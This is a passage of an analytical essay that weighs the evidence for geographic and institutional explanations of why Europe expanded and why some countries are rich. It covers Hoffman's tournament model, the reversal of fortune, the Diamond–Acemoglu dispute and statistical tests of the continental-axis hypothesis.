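Rulers also had to learn from each other. Hoffman says that a ruler can copy an enemy's better armed ship only if their countries are small and close together. In his model, copying also keeps rulers fighting and learning. If only the inventor benefited from each improvement, he would soon be so far ahead that his rival would give up.

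Hoffman's evidence on war frequency fits this account. In his book, he calculates that between 1500 and 1799 Spain was at war with foreign enemies 81 percent of the time, England (later Great Britain) 53 percent and France 52 percent. His figure for China is 3 percent, but it excludes wars against nomads because early guns were of little use against fast-moving horsemen. Excluding these wars still makes the contrast look sharper than it was, especially towards the end of the period, when Qing armies took artillery on campaign against the Zunghars of Central Asia.

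The prices of weapons are more direct evidence of improvement. Hoffman finds that in England, France and Germany, artillery, handguns and gunpowder became cheaper between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century relative to the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. This suggests that European arms makers were becoming steadily more productive at a time when productivity in most trades hardly grew. The prices may understate the progress, because they don't reflect improvements such as a musket that fires faster but costs the same. The effective rate of fire per French infantryman rose several times over between 1600 and 1750, as flintlocks replaced matchlocks and bayonets made pikemen unnecessary.

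Hoffman also finds that guns cost less relative to food in western Europe than in Asia. This comparison is weaker because it uses only a few prices. Expensive food would also make European guns look cheap even if gunsmiths everywhere were equally good.

Falling prices show only that the weapons improved. Japan is better evidence that war was the reason. Its warlords fought each other for most of the sixteenth century, adopted firearms within a few decades of first seeing them, and became very skilled with them. After the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, the wars ended and gun-making changed little for two centuries. Japan's islands and neighbours were the same before and after 1600, so the change in politics is the natural explanation for the slowdown.

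Hoffman's theory has an advantage over Diamond's in explaining the gap between Europeans and other Eurasians because it avoids J. R. McNeill's objection to explaining a temporary lead by permanent terrain. In Hoffman's model, the lead grows gradually as successive wars add improvements, so it could be small in 1600 and large in 1800 without any change in the land.

But a contest between two neighbouring rulers explains conquests on other continents only if the weapons and skills it produces also work there. Sharman's evidence that European armies fought quite differently overseas, and often lost, is a serious problem for Hoffman's account of land warfare before the late eighteenth century. It matters much less at sea, where armed ships did give Europeans an advantage. The tournament model also assumes that Europe had many rulers of similar strength living close together. Hoffman explains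 this division elsewhere in his book, mainly through Europe's political history and the influence of the Western Church. If landforms kept Europe divided instead, geography would be a cause of the politics.

### The reversal of fortune

*Reversal of Fortune* (2002), by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, compares how rich places were before and after Europeans colonized them. In 1500 the Aztecs, the Incas and the peoples of northern India, where the Mughals founded their empire in 1526, were among the richest in the world, while North America, Australia and New Zealand were much less developed. By the late twentieth century the order had reversed, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were roughly ten times as rich as the countries on the territory of the three empires.

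Nobody recorded incomes in 1500, so the economists use the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000 inhabitants as a proxy. Large towns need farmers who produce a surplus and a transport system to deliver it, so urban societies were probably richer. The economists compare estimates of this share for 41 former colonies with income per person in 1995. On average, a country whose urban share in 1500 was 10 percentage points lower was about twice as rich in 1995. This follows from their main estimate of −0.078, which has a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.026. An estimate three times as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

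Guatemala and Uruguay illustrate this. In 1500, about 9.2 percent of the people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns, and none did in what is now Uruguay. The usual relationship between towns and income implies that Guatemala was then about 42 percent richer than Uruguay. By 1995 Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala, close to what the paper's main estimate predicts.

Because the figures for sub-Saharan towns are too sparse, the economists repeat the comparison using population density in 91 former colonies, including African ones. Density is a less certain guide to wealth, since a crowded country can also be poor, but the result is similar. A country 10 percent more densely populated in 1500 was about 4 percent poorer in 1995. Among countries that Europeans never colonized, those with more towns in 1500 are richer today, as one would expect if wealth normally lasts, so something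 about colonization seems to have disrupted that pattern.

The main result is weaker than it may sound. Urbanization in 1500 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the 41 countries' incomes. Removing the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shrinks the estimate from −0.078 to −0.046, which is only marginally significant. Many of the 41 countries also share a history, so they are not really separate cases. The economists recognize this and regroup the data into 14 civilizations, which gives a larger negative estimate (−0.117) but also a larger standard error (0.052).

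Other scholars doubt the data. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) uses a different measure of urbanization that covers more countries, and finds a slightly positive relationship between early and modern income, but this could be due to chance. It also argues that the 2002 measure of density does not properly count people per unit of arable land. Estimates of town sizes in 1500 are bound to be rough, and the reversal evidently depends on which estimates one uses.

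### Geography or institutions?

If the reversal is real, it rules out the simplest geographical explanation of wealth, that some climates always help and others always hinder, because the same places would then have stayed ahead. A more sophisticated explanation is that geography's effect depends on the technology of the time, as Semple argued about the Alps and the railway. Perhaps tropical land was better for early farmers, and temperate land became better once people had heavy ploughs, wheat and cattle. Or perhaps coal and harbours mattered only after industrialization.

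Acemoglu and colleagues use the timing of the reversal to answer the argument about farming. European crops and farming methods spread to the colonies between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, but the reversal happened mostly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth. In 1750 India still produced more industrial goods per person than the future United States, by 7 to 4 on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. The timing also counts against the idea that plunder or epidemics directly caused the reversal, since their effects should have appeared soon after conquest.

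Their answer on coal and harbours is less convincing. When they add coal, minerals and access to the sea to the comparison, the estimate remains negative, at −0.058. But they record only whether a country has coal, not how cheaply people could mine it and move it to a factory. A sample of 41 countries could also easily miss a moderate effect. When they control for climate, they use sixteen measures of temperature, humidity and soil, which is a lot for a sample this small.

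Their own explanation is an "institutional reversal". Where there were many people to exploit, colonizers set up or took over extractive institutions, which concentrate power in a small elite and leave most people at risk of losing what they produce. The Spanish forced Native Americans to work in mines, and elsewhere Europeans took over existing systems of tax and tribute. Where few people lived, Europeans settled and demanded secure property and political rights for themselves. These settler colonies were able to benefit from industry in the nineteenth century because many people there could safely invest.

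For example, a large Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires on the Río de la Plata in 1536. The people nearby were few and did not live in permanent settlements, so the Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to produce food. The Spaniards starved, abandoned the town and moved upriver to Asunción, where the population was denser and they could force people to work. More Europeans later settled Argentina and used little forced labour.

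The example also shows why institutions and geography are hard to separate. Native population density determined where the Spaniards could live off native labor, and it depended partly on how well the land suited farming. The economists accept that geography could influence institutions. They say that death rates among Europeans, which depended on local diseases, largely determined where Europeans settled, and that land suitable for sugar probably encouraged plantation slavery. But they argue that Central America, for instance, is now poor because of its institutions and not directly because of its climate. A different colonial policy could have had a different result on the same land, so this explanation leaves more room for choice than a theory that tropical land always makes people poor.

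### Places and peoples

A place can become rich without the people who used to live there becoming rich. The original paper makes this point in a footnote, adding that much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonization. In *Persistence of Fortune* (2014), Chanda, Cook and Putterman examine what happens to the reversal when they follow populations instead of territories.

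They start with estimates of where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. In the United States, for example, about 18.5 percent of the population in 2000 descended from people who had lived in what is now the United Kingdom. They then average the figures for those ancestral places, weighting each place by its share of the country's ancestry. If half of a country's ancestors came from a region where 10 percent of people lived in towns, and half from one where 2 percent did, the country's adjusted urban share is 6 percent.

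With this adjustment, the reversal disappears. Separate results in the paper's appendix for former colonies outside the Americas, and for those that received few immigrants, help to explain why. The table gives the estimated effect of each measure on income in 1995, with standard errors in brackets. Besides density, it includes the number of millennia since farming began in a region, a measure closer to Diamond's theory.

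| Former colonies compared | Measure of early development | Estimate for territories | Estimate for populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Americas | Population density in 1500 | −0.317 (0.086) | 0.099 (0.116) |
| Few immigrants | Population density in 1500 | 0.078 (0.073) | 0.079 (0.075) |
| Outside the Americas | Millennia of agriculture | −0.042 (0.070) | 0.211 (0.085) |
| Few immigrants | Millennia of agriculture | 0.081 (0.040) | 0.084 (0.040) |

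Colonies that received few immigrants show no reversal even before the adjustment. The reversal seems to come from places that received many. This is a problem for the institutional theory if the theory is that colonizers' rules were enough to reverse a country's fortunes, because India and much of Africa had colonial rulers but few settlers. It is less of a problem if the main change was that good institutions appeared in the settler colonies, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider possible.

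The evidence that wealth stays with populations is weaker than the evidence against the reversal. The adjusted estimates in the table for population density are positive but could easily be due to chance. Those for the number of millennia of agriculture are more reliable. Chanda and colleagues also find no reversal for territories when they instead measure early development by how long people had farmed, their history of organized states, or their technology in 1500.

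EconLog (2016), in a reading club on the paper, describes ancestry as a "mighty confounding variable" that the 2002 study left out. A confounding variable influences both the supposed cause and the effect, making them look connected when they are not. But ancestry in 1995 cannot have influenced population density in 1500. Europeans settled in some places and not others partly because of how many people already lived there, so ancestry is better described as a step between early density and modern income. The paper therefore challenges the explanation of the reversal more than the fact that it happened.

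Chanda and colleagues favour the explanation that settlers brought human capital, meaning skills and education, as an earlier paper by Edward Glaeser and others did. In the appendix to Chanda's paper, each extra millennium of farming among a population's ancestors is associated with about 0.6 more years of schooling in 2010. Acemoglu and colleagues had already looked for a direct influence of European settlers and reported that neither the reversal nor current incomes were related to countries' racial composition. Since settlers brought their skills, laws and trading connections together, it is difficult to tell from national averages which mattered most.

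National averages also cannot show who within a country is rich. Average income in the United States combines the incomes of descendants of settlers, enslaved Africans and Native Americans. So the claim that wealth follows people and their descendants is about countries with different mixtures of ancestry. It also does not support the old racial explanations, because parents pass on land, schooling and political power as well as genes, and settlers took much of their land from others.

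*The persistence of fortune* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2016) compares regions within countries of the Americas and finds that areas with dense populations before Columbus still tend to have more people and economic activity. Mexico City, for instance, stands on the site of Tenochtitlan. This is compatible with a reversal between countries. Regions of one country share most of its laws, so the effects of location are easier to see. A comparison between Mexico and Canada also includes differences in their institutions.

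### Income and conquest

The reversal of fortune concerns later income, not who conquered whom. The study's main comparison includes only former European colonies, so it cannot explain why Spain colonized the Aztecs rather than the reverse. An explanation of Canada's wealth in 1995 could be correct whatever the reasons for Europe's conquests.

Diamond makes two claims that are easy to confuse. His main claim in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* is about which societies had powerful weapons, states and diseases by 1500. He also claims that the same geography explains which countries are rich and poor today. Acemoglu and colleagues say that differences in wealth in 1500 may well reflect geography. If so, the reversal weakens only the second claim.

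The economists come closer to explaining European expansion in a separate paper on Atlantic trade. They find that the rise of Europe between 1500 and 1850 was largely the rise of countries that traded across the Atlantic, including through colonies and slavery. In Britain and the Netherlands, they argue, this trade enriched merchants who then demanded limits on royal power. In this account, good institutions partly resulted from overseas expansion, so they cannot also have started it.

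In Hoffman's model, a king who can tax freely has low political costs and a better chance of winning his wars. The three economists instead emphasize protection from such kings. Britain after the Revolution of 1688 suggests that limits on a ruler can make wars easier to finance. Parliament restricted the king's power but granted him much higher taxes, and lenders trusted a government that could not easily refuse to repay them.

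### The exchange of 2012

In June 2012, Diamond reviewed *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson's book on the institutional theory for general readers. The New York Review of Books then published a letter of protest from Acemoglu and Robinson, and Diamond's reply. Diamond had allowed that institutions might explain perhaps 50 percent of the differences in national prosperity. The dispute was over whether geography explained much of the rest.

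Acemoglu and Robinson argued that tropical disease could not be a major cause of poverty. They pointed to the reversal, and added that life expectancy had risen enormously in many poor countries since the 1940s without making their economies grow faster. Diamond replied that a skilled worker in Zambia who finishes training at 30 can expect only ten productive years before dying at about 40, while one in the United States can work for 35 years.

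His calculation is wrong because an average life span of 40 partly reflects the deaths of many children, and someone who reaches 30 can expect to live well past 40. His other points are better. Workers in the tropics are often ill, and women there lose years of paid work to caring for sick children. The letter's evidence about growth since the 1940s does not rule out these losses, because better health also increased the population, which could hold down income per person for a time.

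The two sides also disagreed over statistics. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that geography has no significant effect on prosperity today after controlling for institutions, and Diamond answered that other economists do find an effect. Even if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, geography could still affect prosperity through institutions, because controlling for institutions removes that indirect effect from the estimate. If malaria kept settlers away from a colony and the colony ended up with extractive institutions, this kind of test would attribute the whole effect to institutions.

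Acemoglu and Robinson argued that institutions must determine whether natural resources help or hurt a country, because diamonds have harmed Sierra Leone and Angola but benefited Botswana. Diamond replied that diamonds and oil encourage corruption and civil war more than iron and timber do. Both claims can be true, since a resource can be more dangerous on average and still do little harm in a well-governed country.

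The most important concession was about farming. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that Diamond's theory correctly predicts an early start to farming in Eurasia but cannot explain the huge differences in prosperity within Eurasia today. Diamond agreed, and said that the timing of farming "merely" explains about half of the differences worldwide. He gave no calculation in the letter. The half he attributed to farming may also overlap with the half he attributed to institutions, because early farming may have helped to produce those institutions.

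Diamond's strongest criticism was that Acemoglu and Robinson do not explain where good institutions come from. In his review, he suggested that their theory treats institutions as if they had appeared at random. In their letter, they called this unfair and wrote that institutions are largely the systematic result of historical processes, which scholars can study, and that geography has sometimes influenced them. Diamond repeated the criticism in his reply, saying that much of their book is a series of stories about particular events at "critical junctures".

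Diamond is right that "institutions" is incomplete as an ultimate cause. But he seems to assume that an explanation fails if it ends with an event that could have turned out differently, which is true only if every large difference between societies has a large and lasting cause. The Revolution of 1688, one of the central cases in *Why Nations Fail*, began with a Dutch invasion fleet that a storm had already turned back once. A full explanation of Britain's institutions would have to include the weather, because James II might have kept his throne if it had held the fleet in port that winter.

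## Whether ultimate causes can be tested

Some critics call Diamond's ultimate causes unfalsifiable because they doubt that anyone can find out whether conditions 13,000 years ago really had the effects he claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false, and the philosopher Karl Popper required this of any scientific theory. Applied to Diamond, "unfalsifiable" can mean any of three complaints, which need separate answers: that there are too few continents to compare, that a defender can adjust the steps of the theory to fit any outcome, or that Diamond judges which animals were suitable for domestication by looking at which ones people domesticated.

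### Too few continents

Comparing Eurasia, Africa, the Americas and Australia involves too few landmasses to show that Eurasia's shape affected its development. Even if shape had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that the landmass with the longest east-west axis would also be the most developed. Researchers usually want the chance of a coincidence to be below one in twenty before they take a pattern seriously.

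Eurasia also differs from the other continents in size, population and number of candidate species, so even a perfect match between shape and development would not show that shape was the cause. Australia is slightly wider from east to west than from north to south, yet its people did not become farmers. Diamond can reasonably answer that they had few suitable plants and animals. But no two landmasses differ in shape alone, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

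The political scientist David Laitin and two colleagues accept this point in their test of the continental-axis hypothesis. In their abstract, which Bellemare (2012) reproduces in *Geography and Culture*, they write that there are too few continents for statistical analysis, so they tested one consequence of the hypothesis on smaller and more numerous cases. If people and crops move more easily along a line of latitude, the effect should also appear in the shapes of empires, the survival of languages and the customs of neighbouring societies.

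### Steps that a defender can adjust

Diamond's argument has many steps between wild species and conquest, and at each one a defender can explain away an awkward case. Blaut complained, for example, that Diamond emphasizes the Isthmus of Panama as a barrier but plays down Eurasia's deserts and mountains. One could similarly suspect that the claim that Europe had the right degree of political division was fitted to the known outcome. Each explanation may be correct, but with enough of them the theory could also have explained a conquest of Europe by peoples from the Americas.

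If a defender can settle five such questions either way, the theory has 2⁵ = 32 versions. If each version had a 10 percent chance of matching history by luck, and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one matched would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 percent. Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a good fit is still much weaker evidence for the theory when the theorist has chosen the version after seeing the history.

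Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a measure first and applying it everywhere. For example, they can calculate the barriers around Mexico and the Fertile Crescent from the same climate data, without considering whether crops crossed them.

### The zebra problem

Eurasians domesticated the horse, but Africans did not domesticate its close relative, the zebra. Diamond attributes this to differences between the animals, not between the people. His argument would be circular if the only evidence that zebras were unsuitable for domestication were that nobody had domesticated them.

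But anyone can check Diamond's conditions for domestication on living animals, and zebras meet most of them. They eat grass, breed in zoos and grow up about as fast as horses, and plains zebras live in family groups with a hierarchy. In his account, their temper rules them out. He writes that zebras become dangerous as they grow older, bite people and do not let go, and injure more American zookeepers each year than tigers do.

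Modern horses have been bred for docility for thousands of years, so a fairer comparison would be with the wild horses that people first domesticated. Nobody recorded the temper of those horses, but Julius Caesar did describe wild cattle. He wrote that nobody could tame the aurochs, the wild ox of the German forests, even by catching it as a calf. Yet people in the Near East had domesticated aurochs some 8,000 years earlier. If they had not, Caesar's remark would now look like good evidence that cattle were unsuitable for domestication.

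Breeding can also change an animal's temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment, reported in 1999 that by the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups were eager for human contact. Zebras take several years to reach breeding age, so ten generations would take at least thirty years.

No known attempt with zebras lasted nearly that long. Colonial officials in East Africa had a good reason to try, because tsetse flies spread a disease that killed their horses and that zebras tolerate better. They trained some zebras to pull carts, and the zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a team through London. But domestication changes a population over many generations, and these efforts only trained individual animals.

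Diamond's claim that the zebra's nature made domestication impossible is falsifiable, but the evidence for it is thin. If fifty years of careful breeding produced a docile herd, the claim would be refuted, but this would not prove that early African herders could have done the same without modern fences and knowledge of breeding. Diamond's explanation also requires a similar judgement about every other large mammal in sub-Saharan Africa, and breeders have given most of them even less attention.

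### The shapes of empires

If people find it easier to farm, fight and govern in a familiar climate, empires should tend to be wider than they are tall. Turchin, Adams and Hall tested this in *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States* (2006), using 62 historical land empires that each covered more than a million square kilometres at their peak. They scored each empire by the logarithm of its east-west extent divided by its north-south extent. Wider empires score above zero and taller ones below, and a two-to-one ratio in either direction gives a score equally far from zero.

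Nearly 80 percent of the empires were wider than they were tall. The average score was 4.83 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores in the table average about 0.31. If these are natural logarithms, a typical empire was a little over a third wider than it was tall.

Turchin and his co-authors counted successive Chinese dynasties as separate empires, which could have made the evidence look stronger than it was. They got much the same result when they kept only the largest empire in each place.

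A more serious problem is that 54 of the 62 empires were based in Europe or Asia. Eurasia is much wider than it is tall, so an empire that grew at random until it ran out of land would also tend to be wide. The seven African empires are a better test because Africa is taller than it is wide, and five of the seven were wider than tall. But most of those five lay between the Mediterranean and the Sahara or along the desert's southern edge, so they are evidence for the influence of climate more than for that of the continent's shape. The only empire from the Americas was the Inca Empire, which ran north to south.

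Turchin and colleagues explain the three strongest exceptions by saying that the empires still expanded within one ecological zone. Egypt followed the Nile, the Incas followed the Andes, and the Khmer empire of Southeast Asia stayed within wet tropical forest. This explanation is reasonable for Egypt and the Incas, but a large forest allows expansion in any direction, so it does not explain why the Khmer empire extended farther north-south than east-west. When Chinese empires expanded into other zones, such as Tibet and the steppe, the explanation is that the Chinese state was strong enough to do it. If the rule can accommodate both empires that stayed in one zone and empires that left it, it risks being adjusted to fit any case. Measuring how much of each empire lay in its original zone would be a better test.

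The pattern is weaker for modern countries. Among the 29 that cover more than a million square kilometres, the average score is not significantly different from zero. It becomes significant when the researchers leave out South America, where the zones run north to south. They suggest that cheap transport and the search for varied resources have weakened the influence of climate. They excluded the overseas empires of the European powers because these were scattered across the sea. That makes sense in a study of shape, but it means the result applies to the expansion of empires like those of the Mongols and Romans, not to Spanish and British expansion overseas.

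### Languages that survive

Laitin and his colleagues studied languages. If one group can spread easily across a region, its language should displace others, so fewer languages should survive in countries that are wide from east to west. According to a report in Nature quoted by UNC Libraries, the researchers calculated the percentage of historically indigenous languages still in use in each of 147 countries and compared it with the country's shape.

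They found the expected relationship, but it was small. Dienekes (2012) quotes two examples from Nature. The model predicts that Mongolia, which is about twice as wide as it is tall, would have 5 percent fewer indigenous languages than Angola, which is roughly square. Peru, which is about twice as tall as it is wide, would have 5 percent more than Angola.

This relationship could be a result of how borders were drawn. Suppose a people spreads from east to west, imposes its language and then draws a border around the territory. The conquest would explain both the country's width and its small number of languages. The researchers therefore looked at how far outsiders had determined each border. In a passage that Opalo quotes in *Sierra Leone is the roundest country in the world (Zimbabwe is third)*, they report suggestive evidence that shape mattered more where outsiders had determined the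 borders. They also grouped neighbouring areas into artificial units that had never been countries, and found a similar relationship.

Language is still an indirect measure. The news report *Shape of countries appears to have had an impact on cultural diversity* (2012) says the team admitted that using language diversity might be a bit of a stretch. A government can suppress languages through its schools without any new crop or tool arriving, and people can adopt their neighbours' crops while keeping their own language. A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Evidence for the Continental Axis Hypothesis* (2019) makes a similar point about these studies and about genetic research that also suggests people moved more easily from east to west. Evidence about where people moved does not directly show how technology spread.

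A critic in RealClearWorld (2012) objected to the suggestion that geography had prevented a blending of cultures that could have reduced distrust and violence, and wrote that the logic of environmental determinism "engulfs" the study. That is a fair objection to treating diversity as a problem, but the finding about shape and language could be correct even if diversity did no harm.

### From wild grasses to incomes

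Ola Olsson and Douglas Hibbs, two economists, tried to test more of the chain at once. Olsson and Hibbs (2002), in *Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development*, a manuscript whose final version appeared in 2005, begin with a model of how farming started. Hunter-gatherers learn to use wild species at a rate that depends on the region's stock of suitable ones, Ã. Their knowledge after t years is

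A(t) = e^(γÃt)

where γ is people's ability to learn, which is the same everywhere. Farming begins when knowledge reaches a fixed threshold A*. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln(A*)/(γÃ)

A region with twice the stock therefore waits half as long. Counting from 11,000 BC, people in the Near East waited about 2,500 years and people in China about 3,500, so the Near East's stock should have been 1.4 times as large as China's. The economists' table gives 9 large domesticable mammals for the Near East, Europe and North Africa and 7 for East Asia, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the prediction. The ratio for the heavy-seeded grasses that Diamond counted is 33 to 6, or 5.5, which is far above it.

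The formula also assumes that every society learns equally fast. This leaves out culture, so the formula cannot show that culture was unimportant. The economists describe the model as stylized and test its general predictions with statistics.

They compare 112 countries, excluding those whose income comes mainly from oil and similar resources. They also exclude the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because colonists brought farming methods there from Europe. Climate, latitude, continental axis and continental size together account for about 80 percent of the variation in the number of suitable wild species. That number alone accounts for almost 40 percent of the variation in countries' 1997 incomes (measured on a logarithmic scale), and it still has a significant effect when the economists control for political institutions. A later paper, *Geography, Biogeography and Why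 Some Countries are Rich and Others Poor* (Olsson and Hibbs, 2004), also concludes that geography works partly through institutions and partly independently of them.

By their estimates, moving from the worst natural conditions to the best would raise income per person from about $1,000 to $8,600. Actual incomes ranged from $369 in Ethiopia to $21,974 in Luxembourg, so even on these figures, much of the difference must have other causes.

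The number 112 is misleading, though. All the countries of the Near East, Europe and North Africa share one pair of figures for grasses and animals, and the countries within each of the other regions also share a pair. The economists acknowledge that the sample has only seven different values for wild species. The estimates may be right, but the usual tests of significance make them look much more certain than they are, because they treat the countries as up to 112 independent observations. The measure of continental axis has only one value for each landmass, so it runs into the earlier problem of too few continents.

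Even so, the axis has no significant relationship with the number of suitable grasses, although it has one with the number of animals. Its relationship with income is only marginally significant. Diamond's hypothesis is mainly about how species spread after domestication, but the model does not let knowledge spread between regions.

The zebra problem also affects the count of animals. The economists call this count the number of "domesticable" mammals, but it includes only the 14 species that people did domesticate. A region therefore scores well partly because its people succeeded in domesticating animals. The count of grasses is more independent, since it includes every wild grass whose seeds weigh more than 10 milligrams on average, whether or not anyone grew it.

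### Eight dates

The most important link in the study, between wild species and the start of farming, relies on only eight regions. The number of suitable species accounts for 67 percent of the variation in when people there began to farm. With so few cases, changing one or two dates can affect the result a great deal.

The economists Olsson and Hibbs list two sets of dates for the first domestication in the Americas, and they used Diamond's. His dates are 3500 BC for both central Mexico and the Andes, while the archaeologist Bruce Smith's are 8000 BC for Mexico and 5800 BC for the Andes. In a simpler comparison, using only their count of large mammals and assigning zero years of farming to Australia and the Pacific, the animals account for about 63 percent of the variation in years of farming with Diamond's dates and about 35 percent with Smith's.

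Later finds suggest that farming began early in Mexico. Dolores Piperno and colleagues reported in 2009 that people in the Balsas valley were using domesticated maize in about 6700 BC. Mexicans had no large domesticable mammals, so an early date weakens the idea that such animals determined when farming began. Diamond could answer that a few domesticated plants do not make a farming economy, and that villages living mainly on crops came much later. He may well be right, but he would then have to apply the same standard to the Near East, where the date of 8500 BC also marks the first domesticated plants.

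Another problem is that the last part of the model assumes the same number of years passes everywhere between the start of farming and the start of industry. Farming reached Britain about 4,500 years after it began in the Near East, so on this assumption Iraq should have industrialized thousands of years before Britain. The study does not show this discrepancy because it gives both countries the same score. Its results may still be informative about differences between large regions, but they cannot explain why the north-western edge of one region overtook the part where farming began.

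Other studies of long-run development follow people instead of places, as Chanda and colleagues did with the reversal of fortune. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2012) survey such studies in *How Deep Are the Roots of Economic Development?* and find that traits passed down over many generations affect incomes today. Following people would let economists include the United States and Australia, but it makes the original environment's influence only one of many things that a population's ancestors passed on.

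### Barriers around the first farms

The most direct test of the continental-axis hypothesis is *Geography is not destiny* (Chira, Gray and Botero, 2024). It uses separate sets of data to test whether differences in climate hinder the spread of crops and customs, and whether Eurasia had fewer such differences.

For the first, they took 1,094 traditional mainland societies from a database of anthropologists' descriptions. They paired each society with up to 100 of its nearest neighbours and recorded whether each pair shared a given trait, such as their main source of food, type of house or rules of inheritance. They ran a separate statistical model for each of 54 traits.

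To measure the barriers between two societies, the researchers compared temperature and rainfall at both places. They used a computer to find the route between the two places where the climate stayed closest to that of the starting point, and added up the differences along it. They did the same for slopes, which make travel harder. The models also allowed for common ancestry, which the researchers estimated from a family tree of languages, and for the possibility that a society had acquired a trait from other neighbours.

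The evidence for Diamond's first claim was fairly good. Neighbouring societies were generally less likely to share a trait if their climates differed, especially traits related to food, housing and property. Obstacles to travel had a larger effect. Societies separated by any of these barriers were less likely to keep the same main type of domestic animal. But differences in temperature had no significant effect on whether they grew the same main type of crop, which supports Blaut's view that farmers can adapt plants to new places.

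To test the second claim, the researchers measured the barriers around 16 places where people first domesticated plants or animals. Seven are in Eurasia, four in Africa and five in the Americas. They averaged the barriers between each society in these places and its 100 nearest neighbours, then did the same for the nearest 100 societies at least 2,500 kilometres away. If Diamond were right, the barriers around the seven Eurasian places should have been consistently lower than around the other nine.

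Eurasia had no clear environmental advantage. Aridity varied more around the Fertile Crescent than around many other centres of early farming, over both short and long distances, because deserts surround its well-watered land. Parts of China had small differences in aridity, but the Yangzi and the northern plateau were among the hardest centres to travel around locally. Since today's climate might differ from that of the first farmers, Chira and colleagues repeated the analysis with reconstructed climates for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, and found no clear advantage for Eurasia at any of these dates.

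The researchers point out several limits. Descriptions of societies vary in quality, and anthropologists divided some traits into finer categories than others. Traits may also spread together, so a barrier to one crop could look like a barrier to the customs that spread with it. Eurasian societies tend to occupy larger areas, which puts neighbours farther apart and could exaggerate Eurasia's barriers, although the statistical method partly separates the effects of distance and climate. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Did Eurasia's dominant East-West axis "turn the fortunes of history"?*, Carlos Botero says that the team does not claim "to have a definitive answer".

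A defender of Diamond could also object that the study's measure of climate omits day length, which Diamond considers important for crops. Another possible objection is that the study averages the barriers to 100 neighbours in every direction, when a crop needs only one good route. Wheat, for example, could reach Europe however hostile the Arabian desert was. These objections leave room for the narrower claim that a few exceptionally good corridors ran through Eurasia, but the study still counts against the broader claim that the continent as a whole was more uniform.

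### How fast did crops travel?

Archaeological dates allow a rough check on how quickly crops spread, which none of these studies measures. By a common estimate, farming crossed Europe from the Near East at about one kilometre a year. Alexander Grobman and colleagues reported in 2012 that people on the northern coast of Peru had maize about 6,700 years ago. That coast is roughly 3,700 kilometres from the Balsas valley, where the finds are roughly 2,000 years older, so maize spread south at about 1.8 kilometres a year. It spread north more slowly, at about 0.4 kilometres a year, reaching what is now the south-western United States, about 1,900 kilometres from the Balsas, around 4,100 years ago.

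Maize therefore spread south faster than farming crossed Europe, but spread north more slowly. The southern route stayed within the tropics, where day length changes little with latitude, while the northern route led into drier country with longer summer days. The dates therefore support the idea that crops spread more easily through similar conditions, but not the rule that they always spread slowly along north-south routes. The speeds are approximate because an older find at either end of a route would change them. Also, the first few cobs in a region do not show that people there lived on maize.

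The evidence for Diamond's theory is thus very uneven from one link to the next.

| Link in the theory | Main evidence | State of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Similar climates help people, crops and customs spread | Empires, languages and 54 cultural traits | Stands, though the effects vary and can be small |
| Eurasia had lower barriers than other continents | Chira and colleagues' comparison of 16 centres | Weakened |
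| More suitable wild species led to earlier farming | Olsson and Hibbs' comparison of eight regions | Plausible, but sensitive to disputed dates |
| Africa's large wild mammals were all unsuitable | Observation and short trials | Largely untested |
| Earlier farming led to higher incomes today | 112 countries with seven values for wild species | Some support between regions, little within them |
| Earlier farming led to conquest | No direct statistical test in these studies | Untested |

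The link between farming and conquest matters most for European expansion. A simple version predicts that the society with the longer history of farming usually wins. Within Eurasia this prediction often fails, as when Mongol herders conquered China, where people had farmed for more than 8,000 years. The prediction fits the conquests of the Americas and Australia much better, but a few western European states carried out nearly all of those conquests with similar ships and weapons, so they are closer to one case than to many independent ones.

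## How much disease explains, and whether geography explains disease

Disease is the most direct link between farming and conquest in Diamond's theory, which traces most epidemic diseases to livestock. This link supports an explanation based mainly on geography only if epidemics did much to decide the conquests and Eurasian farming produced the diseases.

### How many people died

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, so scholars estimate the population from tribute lists, baptisms, reported army sizes and the remains of houses. Their totals range from 8 million to 112 million, according to *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), a review of the evidence by the physician and historian David Jones. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates in every possible way, without judging which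 were better. Their central figure is 60.5 million, and half of their totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They estimate that the population had fallen to about 6 million by 1600, a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 percent. Their popular summary for the World Economic Forum, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), puts the loss at 56 million, about 10 percent of the world's population at the time.

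Koch and colleagues estimate a population loss of 87 to 92 percent, a narrower range than the evidence justifies. Their range accounts for uncertainty about the population in 1492 but assumes a population of 6 million in 1600. Published estimates for the period after the epidemics run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. If the highest were correct for 1600, the loss would be 76 percent.

The 54.5 million is also a difference between two population sizes, not a count of deaths from disease. It includes deaths in wars and mines, and it depends on how many children the survivors had. If a population shrank by 2.5 percent each year because deaths exceeded births, it would fall by 92 percent in a century without any dramatic epidemic. Jones thinks this may have happened in some places, though he accepts that epidemics quickly devastated many others.

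### Smallpox and the fall of two empires

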